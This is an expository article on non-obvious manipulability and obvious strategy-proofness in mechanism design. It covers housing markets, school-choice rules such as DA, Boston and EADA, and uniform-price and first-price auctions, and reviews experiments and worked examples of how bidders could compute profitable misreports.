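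Real preferences may be more complicated. A farmer might lose a subsidy if the allotment falls within a certain band, and so prefer either a little less or a lot more. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* allows any preference with a single ideal amount, and NOM is a strong restriction in this setting. When two people share the good, any rule that is efficient, NOM and based only on their ideal amounts must make one of them a dictator, who always gets their ideal amount.

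A designer can avoid this by settling for a rule that gives everyone their ideal amount when those amounts add up to the total. One family of such rules selects a group whose ideal amounts add up to its members' equal shares, and gives each member their ideal amount. Suppose three farmers share 30 units and ideally want 6, 14 and 20. The first two want 20 units between them, which is two equal shares of 10, so they get 6 and 14, and the third gets the remaining 10.

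NOM is at its most permissive in team formation. *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem* (Fomenko and Varricchio, 2026) studies mechanisms that assign people to activities after each person reports a value for every activity and every possible companion. The aim is the highest total value. Strategy-proof mechanisms cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest total, even when nobody reports negative values. But if people may report any values, including negative ones, every mechanism that achieves the highest total is NOM.

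The proof considers extreme reports by the other participants. If they all report zeros, the total is one participant's own value, so the mechanism gives that participant the best possible result. If they report large enough numbers, they can force the participant into a disliked activity with disliked companions, whatever the participant reports. No lie can improve on the first case or prevent the second. The result does not always hold when reports are restricted. Fomenko and Varricchio find that NOM and achieving the highest total can conflict if either the values for activities or the values for companions must be 0 or 1. They leave open the case in which both must be 0 or 1.

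### Golden tickets and wooden spoons

Since the definition depends only on the best and worst cases, a designer can satisfy it by adjusting only those cases. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2024) turns this into a method for auctions. A *golden ticket* is a set of rival bids against which a bidder wins for free, and a *wooden spoon* is a set against which it loses. An auction is NOM if every possible bid has both, because an honest bidder then gets its full value in the best case and 0 in the worst. A lie can't bring more than the full value and may also bring nothing, so it improves neither case.

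Under mild conditions, NOM auctions need golden tickets. Suppose an auction always sells to the only bidder who offers anything and never charges more than the bid, but an honest bidder could never win for less than 2. If that bidder instead bids 1 and the rivals offer nothing, the bidder wins and pays at most 1. The best case from lying is then better than the best case from honesty, so the lie is obvious and the auction is not NOM.

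Archbold and colleagues use this to design auctions that collect almost as much as a pay-as-bid auction would from the same bids. Suppose there are ten identical licences and more than ten bidders who want one each. Every winner pays its own bid, except that the lowest winner pays nothing when all ten licences sell. The free licence costs the seller at most a tenth of the total winning bids, since the lowest of ten bids cannot be more than their average. The auction is NOM, but nearly every winner would have gained by bidding less, and the revenue depends on bidders bidding honestly anyway.

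A single-item first-price auction becomes NOM with one added rule, that the winner pays nothing if every rival bids exactly zero. This exception might never arise in practice, but it raises the best-case payoff of an honest bid of 10 from 0 to 10, so a bid of 7 is no longer an obvious lie.

The clause seems very unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. A bidder who sees the point of shading in an ordinary first-price auction would surely see it here too, since a bid of 7 can still win at a price of 7 and bring a gain of 3, while an honest bid against the same rivals brings nothing. The clause deters only a bidder who considers just the best and worst outcomes. Troyan and Morrill's theorem describes that bidder correctly, but passing the test is not good evidence of how anyone who reads the rules will bid.

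### When everything passes

The most sweeping criticism of NOM concerns barter. In a *housing market*, each participant owns one indivisible object, and a mechanism reassigns the objects without money. Kidney exchange is a real example, in which each patient brings a willing but incompatible donor. In November 2026, Doi and colleagues showed that every mechanism meeting two modest requirements is NOM. The mechanism must be *individually rational*, meaning that nobody ends up with something worse than they brought, and *pair-efficient*, meaning that no two participants would both gain by swapping what they end up with. The proof assumes very little about preferences. It is enough, for example, that any object could be a participant's favourite.

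We can prove this by comparing honesty with lying in the worst and best cases. At worst, an honest owner keeps their own house. Lying can't improve that worst case, because all the others might like their own houses best, and the liar would then keep their own house too. In the best case, the owner of the honest owner's favourite house wants theirs in return, while everyone else wants to stay put. The mechanism must then make the swap, so an honest owner can already get their favourite house.

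NOM allows every reasonable mechanism, but full strategy-proofness leaves the designer only one of them. Ma proved in 1994 that *top trading cycles* (TTC) is the only strategy-proof mechanism that is also individually rational and fully efficient. In TTC, everyone points to the owner of the house they like best, those who form a closed loop trade and leave, and the rest start again.

Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues (2026) independently reached nearly the same result in *Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*. They describe a mechanism that is not obviously manipulable even though it allows a profitable lie. It runs TTC within each town first and then across towns. In a version of their example, Ann and Bob live in one town and Cleo in another. Ann and Bob both like Cleo's house best and each other's second best. Cleo likes Bob's house best, then Ann's.

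If everyone is honest, Ann and Bob swap houses in the first round. Ann then trades Bob's old house to Cleo, who wants it, for Cleo's, and Bob is left with Ann's. If Bob instead claims to prefer his own house to Ann's, he still has his house when the second round begins and trades it for Cleo's. The lie benefits him, but it isn't obvious, because whether or not he lies, his best possible outcome is getting Cleo's house and his worst is keeping his own.

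Doi and colleagues respond with a stricter standard for coalitions. One result improves on another if it is better for at least one member and worse for none. A best case of a joint report is a possible result that no other possible result improves on, and a worst case is one that improves on no other possible result. The members may disagree about which result is best, so a coalition can have several best and worst cases. A joint lie is an *obvious group manipulation* if one of its best cases improves on every best case of honesty, or if all its worst cases improve on some worst case of honesty.

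Bob and Cleo can jointly arrange such a lie. Cleo reports honestly, and Bob claims to prefer his own house to Ann's. They then swap with each other whatever Ann reports, and both get their favourite house. If Bob had also reported honestly, he could have ended up with Ann's house and Cleo could have gained nothing.

Ruling out obvious group manipulations makes TTC once again the only individually rational and pair-efficient mechanism when participants may rank the houses in any order. This requirement is stronger than ruling out obvious individual manipulations partly because larger coalitions have fewer reports to guess. A coalition of everyone has none to guess, so all its profitable lies are obvious.

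Researchers have not settled on one group version of NOM. Bonifacio, Arribillaga and Fioravanti define the best and worst cases separately for each member, and *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) applies the idea to elections. Demoor and colleagues consider only individual lies but assume that each participant knows the reports of its own group. Their condition is equivalent to ordinary NOM when every group has one member and to strategy-proofness when a single group contains everyone.

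Demoor and colleagues stress that their result is specific to markets in which participants start out owning something. Ownership fixes the worst case before anyone reports anything. Where nobody owns the places, as in school choice, the worst case depends on the mechanism, and NOM can rule some mechanisms out. Even Troyan's rank-minimising rules are NOM only under an extra condition, according to Demoor and colleagues' account of his 2024 analysis.

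Whether a mechanism passes depends on how far a participant's own report limits its possible results. In barter, large elections and team formation with unlimited values, the others can push a participant to its best or worst possible result whatever it reports, so almost any mechanism passes. But in the Boston mechanism, Maya can rule out C by ranking B first, and a parent could notice from past years' results that no child with top priority at B who ranked it first was ever turned away. Under DA she has no reason to tell that lie, because she can rank A first and still fall back on B. Cities choose between these two mechanisms, and NOM distinguishes them without any assumption about what families believe about one another.

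## Do people behave as the two concepts predict?

OSP depends on the claim that people make fewer mistakes when honesty is obviously the best strategy than when it is best but not obviously so. Experiments support this claim fairly well, although people may not play better for the reason Li gave. NOM depends on two claims: that people overlook profitable lies that are not obvious, and that they tell the truth when they overlook them. Only the first has much support.

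### Three pairs of mechanisms

Li tested his concept in August 2015 on 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four. He compared three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair are strategy-proof and give the same result when everyone plays the dominant strategy, but only one is OSP.

- **Second-price and ascending auctions.** Each participant learned what a money prize was worth to them, between $10 and $130, and bid for it. In the ascending auction, the screen showed the rising price and the number of bidders still in.
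- **The same auctions with a secret markup.** The computer drew a markup of up to $3 and revealed it only afterwards. The highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by more than the markup, and paid that bid plus the markup. Honest bidding is still dominant, but nobody could have met these rules before.
- **Serial dictatorships.** Four people divided four prizes of up to $1.25 in a random order, either by submitting ranked lists or by picking in turn.

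Participants played ten rounds of each game they were assigned and saw the results after every round. For the auctions, Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is also the gap between the actual price and the price under honest bidding.

| Auction | Rounds | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, ascending price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
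| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With secret markup | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With secret markup | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

With honest bidding, the winner of a standard auction could expect a profit of about $4, and the average error in the early sealed-bid rounds was twice that. Practice helped, but the sealed bidders still made larger errors in their last five rounds than the ascending bidders had made in their first five.

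In the serial dictatorships, 36 per cent of games with ranked lists ended in the wrong allocation, compared with 7 per cent of games in which people picked in turn. People only had to rank four sums of money by size, yet 29 per cent of the lists contained a mistake. The most common mistake was to put the second-largest prize first.

In 2017 Li repeated the dictatorship experiment with 404 participants, who each played one round for higher prizes of up to $15. The allocation was wrong in 40 per cent of games where participants submitted ranked lists and 8 per cent of games where they picked in turn. Participants who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average, so carelessness over small sums does not explain the result.

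Quantal response equilibrium, a standard theory of noisy choice in which people make mistakes more often when those mistakes lose them less money, doesn't explain why people made smaller errors in the ascending auction than in the sealed-bid one either. In Li's simulations, it predicted larger errors in the ascending auction.

### Which part of the clock helps?

In an ascending auction, unlike a sealed one, bidders watch the price climb, decide at one price at a time, and see rivals leave. Only deciding at one price at a time makes honesty obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, report an experiment that separates these three features.

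They ran it in Berlin in late 2017 with about 340 participants, using Li's instructions and the same random draws of values. Their results for his two standard auctions closely matched his. They also added three formats in between these two. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run upwards while the computer dropped each bidder at the price they had bid. Nobody can act once the clock starts, so this is still a second-price auction and is not OSP.

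Moving from the sealed auction to Li's ascending auction in three steps, they found that each step contributed roughly this much of the total reduction in errors after the first three rounds:

| Step | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Replay the sealed bids on a rising clock | 50% |
| Let people bid live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Show how many rivals are still bidding | Almost 40% |

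The step that creates obvious dominance contributed least. In theory, the third step should not matter, because a rival's exit gives bidders no information about what the prize is worth to them. In the plain sealed auction, people learned from experience to overbid, and eventually about 40 per cent of their bids were more than €1 above their value, compared with under 20 per cent in every other format. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people do not look for a dominant strategy and so miss it, even when it is obvious in Li's sense. People discover it from feedback, and it matters how the feedback is presented.

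The first-round results are more favorable to OSP. Before anyone had received feedback, people who bid live on a clock missed their value by €6 to €10 on average, compared with €12 to €15 for people who submitted sealed bids. This comparison may matter most to a designer, since many people take part in a school match or a large auction only once.

The advantage of live bidding might still reflect familiarity, since most people have seen an ascending auction. In the unfamiliar markup version, live bidding gave no advantage even at the start, but by then everyone had played ten ordinary rounds. The Berlin experiment did not test serial dictatorships, so Li's one-round version is still good evidence that people play better when they choose in turn.

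### The case that people overlook hidden lies

*Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (Archbold and colleagues) traces the motivation for NOM to evidence that people who face manipulable mechanisms fail to recognise when to lie, and gives four examples from the field. Two involve obvious lies: families misreport their preferences under the Boston mechanism, and bidders shade their bids in pay-as-bid auctions. In the other two, the profitable lies are hidden. There is little evidence of cheating in uniform-price auctions, which governments use to sell bonds, and DA works well in matching doctors to hospitals, even though hospitals could hire better doctors by lying.

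The pattern matches NOM's prediction, but the second pair of examples is weaker evidence than the first. Researchers who study real auctions cannot see what bidders think the goods are worth, so bidders may lie without being detected. An honest bidder in a bond auction may also have noticed that lying could be profitable but found it not worth the trouble, because a single bidder seldom sets the price in a large auction.

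In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each school or prize is worth to a participant, and so can spot every lie. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, review some thirty school-choice experiments and find that participants consistently lie much more under the Boston mechanism than under DA. People seem to respond to obvious opportunities to gain by lying, though not always skilfully. When Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, told participants which strategy was best for them, more of them were honest under DA, but they were no more likely to adopt equilibrium strategies under Boston.

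Comparing Boston with DA can't show whether people overlook profitable lies that aren't obvious, though, because DA has no profitable lies for students. Testing this requires a mechanism that has such lies.

### Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

The best-studied mechanism of this kind is *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* (EADA), which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010. It addresses a weakness of DA, which respects every child's priority but can leave children at schools they would gladly swap. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites an estimate that about 4,300 pupils in New York's 2006–7 high-school match could have gone to a school they preferred without making anyone else worse off. The Flemish education ministry has taken first steps towards adopting EADA.

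Suppose three children, Omar, Ines and Tess, apply to three schools with one place each. School A gives Omar priority over Ines. School C gives priority to Ines, then Tess, then Omar.

| Child | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | C | B |
| Omar | C | A | B |
| Tess | C | B | A |

DA proceeds as follows:

1. Ines applies to A. Omar and Tess apply to C, which keeps Tess and rejects Omar.
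2. Omar applies to A, which drops Ines for him.
3. Ines applies to C, which drops Tess for her.
4. Tess applies to B and gets in.

Ines ends up at C and Omar at A, and each would prefer the other's place. This happened because Tess applied to C and displaced Omar, who then displaced Ines at A, who then displaced Tess at C. Tess's priority over Omar at C didn't help her, and it kept the other two from getting their first choices.

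EADA removes such chains. In the version that Freer and colleagues explained to their participants, EADA runs DA, finds the schools that never rejected anyone, and makes the assignments to those schools final. It then runs DA again for the remaining children, and repeats until every child has a place. Here B never rejected anyone, so Tess keeps B. In the second run, Ines gets A and Omar gets C.

Nobody does worse than under DA, but Tess would rather have C, where she has priority over Omar. Economists call her complaint *justified envy*. Kesten's original version therefore asks children in advance whether they will waive such priorities, which they can do without ending up worse off.

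The adjustment also makes lying profitable. Suppose Ines actually prefers B to C. If she says so, she applies to B after A drops her, the chain stops, and she ends up at B. If she submits the false ranking in the table, she gets A, her favourite, by claiming a place that she does not want but Omar will trade for.

But the lie is risky. If Omar likes A best, he has no reason to trade, and Ines is stuck at C, the school she likes least. Lying has a worse worst case than telling the truth, and its best case is no better, so it is not an obvious manipulation. EADA improves on a stable matching, so it is NOM by Troyan and Morrill's result.

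### More honest than under a strategy-proof rule

Cerrone and colleagues ran the first experiment on EADA online in 2020, with 500 participants. Groups of five competed for five places over 20 rounds. Participants knew everyone's preferences and priorities, and they received no advice on whether to be honest. They submitted honest rankings 44 per cent of the time under DA and 67 per cent under EADA.

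Participants were honest more often under EADA, which is manipulable, than under a strategy-proof mechanism. This can't show that people overlook profitable lies, as NOM predicts they will under EADA, because in the market they faced, nobody could gain by lying if the others were honest.

In 2023 Cerrone and colleagues added two markets in which some participants could gain by lying, with 470 participants in the analysis. Participants were again honest more often under EADA than under DA. The researchers had worked out which combinations of lies participants would be most likely to settle on if they played an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own report. No group played any of these combinations, even though everyone had full information.

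People are more honest under EADA, and Cerrone and colleagues suggest this is because it is so complicated that people give up on strategy and report the truth by default. They also found that the participants who gained most from EADA were the most honest.

Neither explanation accounts for one of their other results. The honesty rate was 71 per cent when participants could choose whether to waive their priorities and 62 per cent when the waiver was compulsory, although making it compulsory gives nobody a new reason to lie. Participants may have resented losing the choice, or felt that their ranking was the only influence they had left.

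Honesty does not always follow incentives in other mechanisms either. Cerrone and colleagues cite three experiments with a version of deferred acceptance (DA) in which students apply to one school at a time. Students were more honest under this version than under ordinary DA, even though only ordinary DA is strategy-proof for them.

### Parents who lie, and lie badly

Freer and colleagues obtained very different results with EADA, in an experiment that more closely resembled real school choice. They recruited 324 parents around Colchester, England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven schools, and each person submitted one ranking. A first choice paid £55 and a last choice £2. Participants saw their own priority at each school and how many others liked it best, but not the others' full rankings.

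The parents faced DA, EADA or the rank-minimising mechanism, which aims for the best average rank. Only DA is strategy-proof. The table shows what the parents did and how each lie affected the liar's place when everyone else's report stayed the same.

| | DA | EADA | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Lie with no effect | 61% | 44% | 30% |
| Lie that led to a worse school | 13% | 27% | 41% |
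| Lie that led to a better school | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The differences in honesty between the three mechanisms are not statistically significant. The students, who faced only DA, were honest 26 per cent of the time when the stakes were the same and 18 per cent when they were halved.

Most of these people understood the rules. About 88 per cent of parents passed a quiz on their mechanism within ten minutes. In four of the 18 positions, the participant's priority guaranteed a place at their favourite school. Ranking that school first was then obviously dominant, because it was certain to bring the best possible result. Under DA, only one of the 24 parents in these positions failed to rank it first, although 16 of 48 students did.

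In other work, people misreported their preferences in the same ways under every mechanism. They moved schools that seemed out of reach down their lists and popular schools up, although neither change can help under deferred acceptance (DA).

Nobody gained by lying under EADA, although profitable lies existed. For example, one participant could have moved from their third choice to their second by submitting a particular false ranking. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 18 positions offered a profitable lie. Some participants did gain by lying under the rank-minimising rule, but that rule breaks ties at random, so some of those gains may be due to luck.

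The two experiments on EADA are hard to reconcile. They differ in the number of schools, in how much participants knew and in how often they played. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, because honesty under EADA did not rise over the 20 rounds of the earlier experiment. Honesty under DA alone has ranged from 16 per cent to over 90 per cent across past experiments, so the set-up seems to matter at least as much as the mechanism. (Language models are considerably more honest than people under both DA and EADA, as Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found.)

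### Missing a good lie is not the same as telling the truth

The parents treated DA and EADA alike, as predicted for participants with limited reasoning. But NOM works as intended only if people tell the truth when they are in doubt, and about seven in ten parents did not.

Pycia and Troyan (2023) note growing evidence that people also lie where lying can never help. This happens outside the laboratory too, when the stakes are high. Some applicants in the American medical match and to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology have misreported their preferences under versions of deferred acceptance.

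Under a strategy-proof rule, such lies do fairly little damage. Most of the parents' lies under DA changed nothing for the parent who told them. Lies can do more damage under a mechanism that is only NOM, because designers usually choose it for a benefit that depends on honest reports. EADA, for example, is supposed to leave no group of children who would all prefer to trade school places. Freer and colleagues simulated thousands of markets by recombining the rankings parents gave, and EADA achieved this in only 2.6 per cent of them. They then replaced some of the false rankings with honest ones to see how that figure changed.

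| Share of honest rankings | Markets with no mutually beneficial trades left |
|---|---|
| 29% (as observed) | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.8% |
| 70% | 33.2% |
| 90% | 72.2% |

The share of children with justified envy was 29 per cent under EADA, twice the figure under DA. The parents' lies had removed most of EADA's advantage over DA, and no parent gained from them.

The parents were clearly willing to lie, so something else must have kept them from benefiting. They may have reasoned poorly, or they may have lacked information, since they did not know one another's rankings. The markets that Cerrone and colleagues added in 2023 suggest the problem was poor reasoning, because participants there had all the information they needed and still did not reach an equilibrium.

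Greater ability did not obviously help, at least within the human range. Parents and students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning lied more often. Under EADA, they also tended to end up at worse schools, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

When all the participants were human, NOM mechanisms did little to stop people from lying, but they protected fairly well against profitable lies because the people who tried to game the rules were bad at it.

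## What does an exact bidder gain where the lies are only hidden?

People who try to game a NOM mechanism mostly fail, but an exact bidder would succeed. Two made-up NOM auctions, small enough to work out in full, illustrate the resulting losses.

### Two units at one price

A seller offers two identical units in a uniform-price auction. Each bidder bids one amount for a first unit and another for a second. The two highest bids win, and the winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit they win. Our bidder now values a first unit at 10 and a second at 9, and the rules let rivals bid up to 20 for both.

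Like other uniform-price auctions, this one is NOM. Honesty brings 19 at best and 0 at worst, and no lie has a better best case or a better worst case. Shinozaki (2023), in *Non-obvious manipulability and efficiency in package assignment problems with money*, proves that only the best case needs checking for many auctions. An auction that is efficient, never leaves an honest bidder worse off than staying away and never pays bidders is NOM exactly when an honest bidder could win everything for free against some set of rival reports.

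Suppose there is one rival, who wants a single unit and values it at 8. This rival has no reason to lie, because its bid never sets the price when it wins. If our bidder bids 10 and 9, it wins both units at a price of 8 each and gains 19 − 16 = 3. If it bids 10 and 0, each bidder wins one unit, the highest losing bid is 0, and our bidder gains 10. It gives up a profit of 1 on the second unit, but the price of its first unit falls from 8 to 0. Economists call this *demand reduction*.

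The lie also benefits our bidder when it is unsure of the rival's value. Suppose that value, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and let b be our bidder's bid for the second unit.

- If v is below b, our bidder wins both units at a price of v and gains 19 − 2v.
- If v is above b, it wins one unit, pays its own losing bid b, and gains 10 − b.

The first case adds (19b − b²)/10 to the average gain and the second adds (10 − b)²/10, for a total of 10 − 0.1b. On average, then, an honest second bid of 9 earns 9.1 and a second bid of 0 earns 10.

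Our bidder gains only 0.9 from the lie, but the lie affects the others far more. The table also gives results for a *Vickrey auction*, the strategy-proof way to sell several units, in which each winner pays the other bidders' bids that its wins displaced.

| Average result | Our bidder's gain | Rival's gain | Seller's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, our bidder honest | 9.10 | 0.05 | 9.90 | 19.05 |
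| Uniform price, our bidder exact | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 15.00 |
| Vickrey | 14.05 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 19.05 |

Our bidder gains 0.90, but the seller loses 9.90. Of the difference, 4.95 goes to the rival, who gets a unit for free, and 4.05 is lost because the second unit usually goes to the bidder who values it less. Moving from a Vickrey auction to a uniform price doubles the seller's revenue if the bidders are honest, but reduces it to zero if one of them is exact.

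The lie is hidden only from a bidder who thinks that rivals might want both units. If our bidder knows that its single rival wants just one, bidding 0 for the second unit guarantees a gain of 10. Bidding honestly guarantees only 1, the gain when the rival bids more than 9. The lie now has the better worst case, so it is obvious, and a limited bidder could find it too. Honest bidding still earns more if the rival bids below 4.50.

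### Demand reduction in real auctions

Only one bidder in the example wants two units, but in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) study a case where both bidders do. Each bidder has the same value for either unit, drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. In one equilibrium, both bid honestly for a first unit and 0 for a second. Each wins one unit at the highest losing bid, which is 0, so the seller earns nothing whatever the values. In another equilibrium, both bid honestly for both units, and the seller earns 66.67 on average.

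Honest bidding stops being an equilibrium if each bidder values a second unit even slightly less than the first. The equilibrium that earns the seller nothing is then the only one in which both bidders follow the same rule and never bid less when their values are higher. *Multi-unit auctions with uniform prices* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn, 1998) had already found that equilibria of this auction often have very low prices.

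Demand reduction is a hidden lie that people do find. Ausubel and colleagues list several experiments that found it in the laboratory, over the internet and in auctions of sports cards. In the sports-card auctions, it shrank as the number of bidders grew but did not disappear. So the evidence that people overlook hidden lies, which comes mostly from matching, does not carry over well to small auctions. These experiments also conflict with *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, which cites the lack of evidence of cheating in uniform-price auctions as support for NOM.

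Governments use this format to raise large sums. The US Treasury has sold all its marketable securities at a uniform price since November 1998, and in a 2009 survey of 48 countries, 18 used the format for at least some of their debt. Many dealers take part in the American auctions, but the top five typically buy nearly half of an issue, so a large dealer's own bids can move the price. However, *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) classifies the uniform-price auction, but not the pay-as-bid auction, as strategy-proof in the large, meaning that the expected gain from any lie shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows.

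### A first-price auction with a free win

The second illustration is a first-price auction for one item. It is NOM only because of its golden-ticket clause, under which the winner pays nothing if every other bid is zero. The two bidders' values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A value of exactly zero has probability zero, so the clause never applies against an honest rival.

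If both bidders are honest, the winner pays the higher of the two values, which averages 2/3. Neither bidder gains anything.

Now suppose one bidder is exact. If its value is v and it bids b, it beats an honest rival with probability b and gains v − b when it does. Its expected gain, b(v − b), is largest at b = v/2, so it bids half its value. The seller receives the higher of v/2 and the rival's value. For a given v, this averages 1/2 + v²/8, and since v² averages 1/3, the seller's average revenue is 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24.

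If both bidders are exact, each still bids half its value. Against a rival that bids half its value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b instead of b. This doubles the expected gain from every bid up to 1/2, so the best bid doesn't change. The seller now receives half the higher value, or 1/3 on average.

| Bidders | Seller's revenue | Exact bidder's gain | Honest bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
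| Both honest | 2/3 | – | 0 |
| One exact, one honest | 13/24 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Both exact | 1/3 | 1/6 each | – |
| Second-price auction, any bidders | 1/3 | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |

The honest bidder in the mixed auction wins three times out of four but gains nothing, because when it wins it pays exactly what the item is worth to it. It would have gained 1/6 on average by bidding honestly in a second-price auction.

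### A free win that invites overbidding

The clause in this example is harmless because it never applies, but one that does apply can create a new reason to lie, as in one of Shinozaki's auctions. He looks for auctions that are efficient when bidders have budget limits, a setting in which no strategy-proof auction is all three of efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised. His solution is a pay-as-bid auction that gives everything for free to a bidder whose reported values are far enough above everyone else's. With one item and three bidders, this means more than twice the highest rival report.

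The auction is NOM, but our bidder can still gain by lying. Suppose it values the item at 10 and faces honest rivals with values of 8 and 4. An honest report of 10 wins at a price of 10 and gains nothing. A report of 17 is more than twice 8, so it wins for free and gains 10. This lie is risky because against a rival who reports 9, our bidder would pay 17 and lose 7. If our bidder knows that its rivals are honest and that neither values the item above 20, it can safely report 41 and take the item for free every time, even when it values the item least.

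If all three bidders reason this way, no set of reports is stable. Whatever the others report, a bidder can win for free by reporting more than twice the highest of them, which is always possible because Shinozaki's theorem assumes no ceiling on values. He proves the auction is efficient, but only for honest reports.

### What the designer gets for giving up strategy-proofness

In both illustrations, the designer gave up strategy-proofness for revenue, and honest bidders brought in twice what the strategy-proof auction earned. With exact bidders, revenue fell to the strategy-proof auction's level in the first-price auction and below it in the uniform-price auction.

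The first-price result follows from a general theorem. When bidders' values are independent, two auctions that always give the goods to the same people earn the seller the same revenue on average, provided that a bidder who places no value on the goods gains nothing in either. When two exact bidders each bid half their value, the item goes to whoever values it more, as in the second-price auction, so average revenue is the same. No choice of golden tickets can raise it as long as bidders play this equilibrium.

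The gain doesn't always vanish. Ausubel and colleagues calculate equilibrium revenues for two items when the bidders' values come from different ranges. A pay-as-bid auction earns 61.19 and a Vickrey auction 55.56 in one case, but 61.99 and 73.33 in another. A free-win clause that applies only against bids of zero would make the pay-as-bid auction NOM and should hardly change these figures. With exact bidders, then, a designer has to compare equilibria to find out which auction will earn more, because passing the NOM test is little guide to revenue.

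Revenue guarantees also depend on what the bidders report. The golden-ticket design of Archbold and colleagues collects nearly the full sum of the winning bids when there are many winners, but that sum halves if every bidder halves its bid. In their version for buying services, the buyer never pays more than twice the reported cost of the second-best set of suppliers, so this limit can rise if suppliers overstate their costs.

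Sometimes the designer wants fairness instead. Kurashita and Sakai (2026), in *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, study the sale of identical objects to people who want one each. Their fairness standard requires everyone to find their own result exactly as good as one common combination of object and payment. Strategy-proof mechanisms that meet this standard leave the objects unsold in most cases. Relaxing strategy-proofness to NOM lets the seller allocate them all, but mostly by charging winners their full bids. These mechanisms satisfy NOM only because the losing participants might all report a value of zero, and Kurashita and Sakai call the possibility "highly limited". An exact participant would bid less than its value, so the result would be fair only according to the false reports.

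The Boston mechanism for school choice offers a parallel, although it is obviously manipulable and so not a NOM case. Its appeal is that many children get their first choice. Ortega (2025), in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, studies markets with equal numbers of children and single-place schools, where preferences and priorities are random. If everyone reports honestly, the mechanism gives about 63 per cent of children their first choice in a large market, compared with 50 per cent under several other efficient mechanisms. In every equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, the share getting their first choice falls towards zero as the market grows.

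The share falls slowly. Ortega estimates it at about 1/log n for n children under the equilibrium that is best for them, or roughly one in seven when there are 1,000. In a market of that size, the average child gets their 7th choice when everyone is honest and their 145th in the worst equilibrium, though in other equilibria the average is nearly as good as under honesty. Real families' preferences overlap much more than random ones, so the exact numbers matter less than the disappearance of the advantage.

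### How a bidder computes its best report

An exact bidder that knows the others' reports can try every possible report and keep the best. With whole-dollar bids from 0 to 20, and a second bid no higher than the first, a bidder for two units has 231 possible reports. In a uniform-price auction it needs fewer trials, because it only has to decide how many units to win. It bids high for that many and 0 for the rest, and the highest losing rival bid sets the price. Against the rival who bids 8, it earns 0 by winning no units, 10 by winning one and 3 by winning two. With fifty units for sale, it would have 51 options to compare.

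Twenty schools can be ranked in more than two billion billion ways, but a bidder that knows how the mechanism works often doesn't have to try them all. Under the Boston mechanism, a child who can get into a school at all can get in by ranking it first, so it is enough to try twenty rankings, each with a different school first.

A bidder that knows only a distribution of the others' reports can sometimes find its best report with a formula, as in the two auctions above. Otherwise it can draw 10,000 sets of rival bids from past auctions, simulate each of its own 231 reports against every set, and keep the report that did best on average. This takes about 2.3 million runs, each of which only sorts a few numbers. In the two-unit example, 10,000 draws would estimate the average gain from honesty with a typical error of about 0.06, while the lie is worth 0.9.

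The same reasoning applies to Ines's lie under EADA. Honesty always gets her B, while the lie gets her A if Omar wants C and leaves her with C otherwise. Suppose A is worth 10 to her, B is worth 6 and C is worth nothing. If p is the probability that Omar wants C, the lie is worth 10p on average, so she should lie if p is above 0.6. Her decision doesn't depend on the worst-case comparison that kept this lie from being obvious.

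Even a bidder with no beliefs about its rivals can compute a better bid than its true value. *Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions under Limited Information* (Kasberger and Woodward, 2025) characterises the bids that minimise a bidder's largest possible loss from not knowing what its opponents will do, and finds that they are easy to compute. For example, say a bidder in a first-price auction values the single item at 10 and bids b. If its only rival bids almost nothing, the bidder has overpaid by nearly b. If the rival bids just above b, the bidder has missed a gain of nearly 10 − b. The larger of these two losses is smallest at b = 5, so a bidder who knows nothing about its rival bids half its value. The golden-ticket clause makes no difference, because a rival's bid of one cent turns it off.

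When the rivals are exact too, each bidder's best report depends on the others' reports, so the bidder needs an equilibrium. A simple way to look for one is to start with a guess, such as honest reports, compute everyone's best reply, then compute the best replies to those, and stop when nothing changes. In the first-price illustration, this takes one round. In the auction where both bidders value two units equally, the result depends on the starting guess, because two honest reports are best replies to each other, and so are two reports that bid 0 for the second unit. In Shinozaki's auction, the process never stops, because someone can always gain by reporting more than twice the highest rival report.

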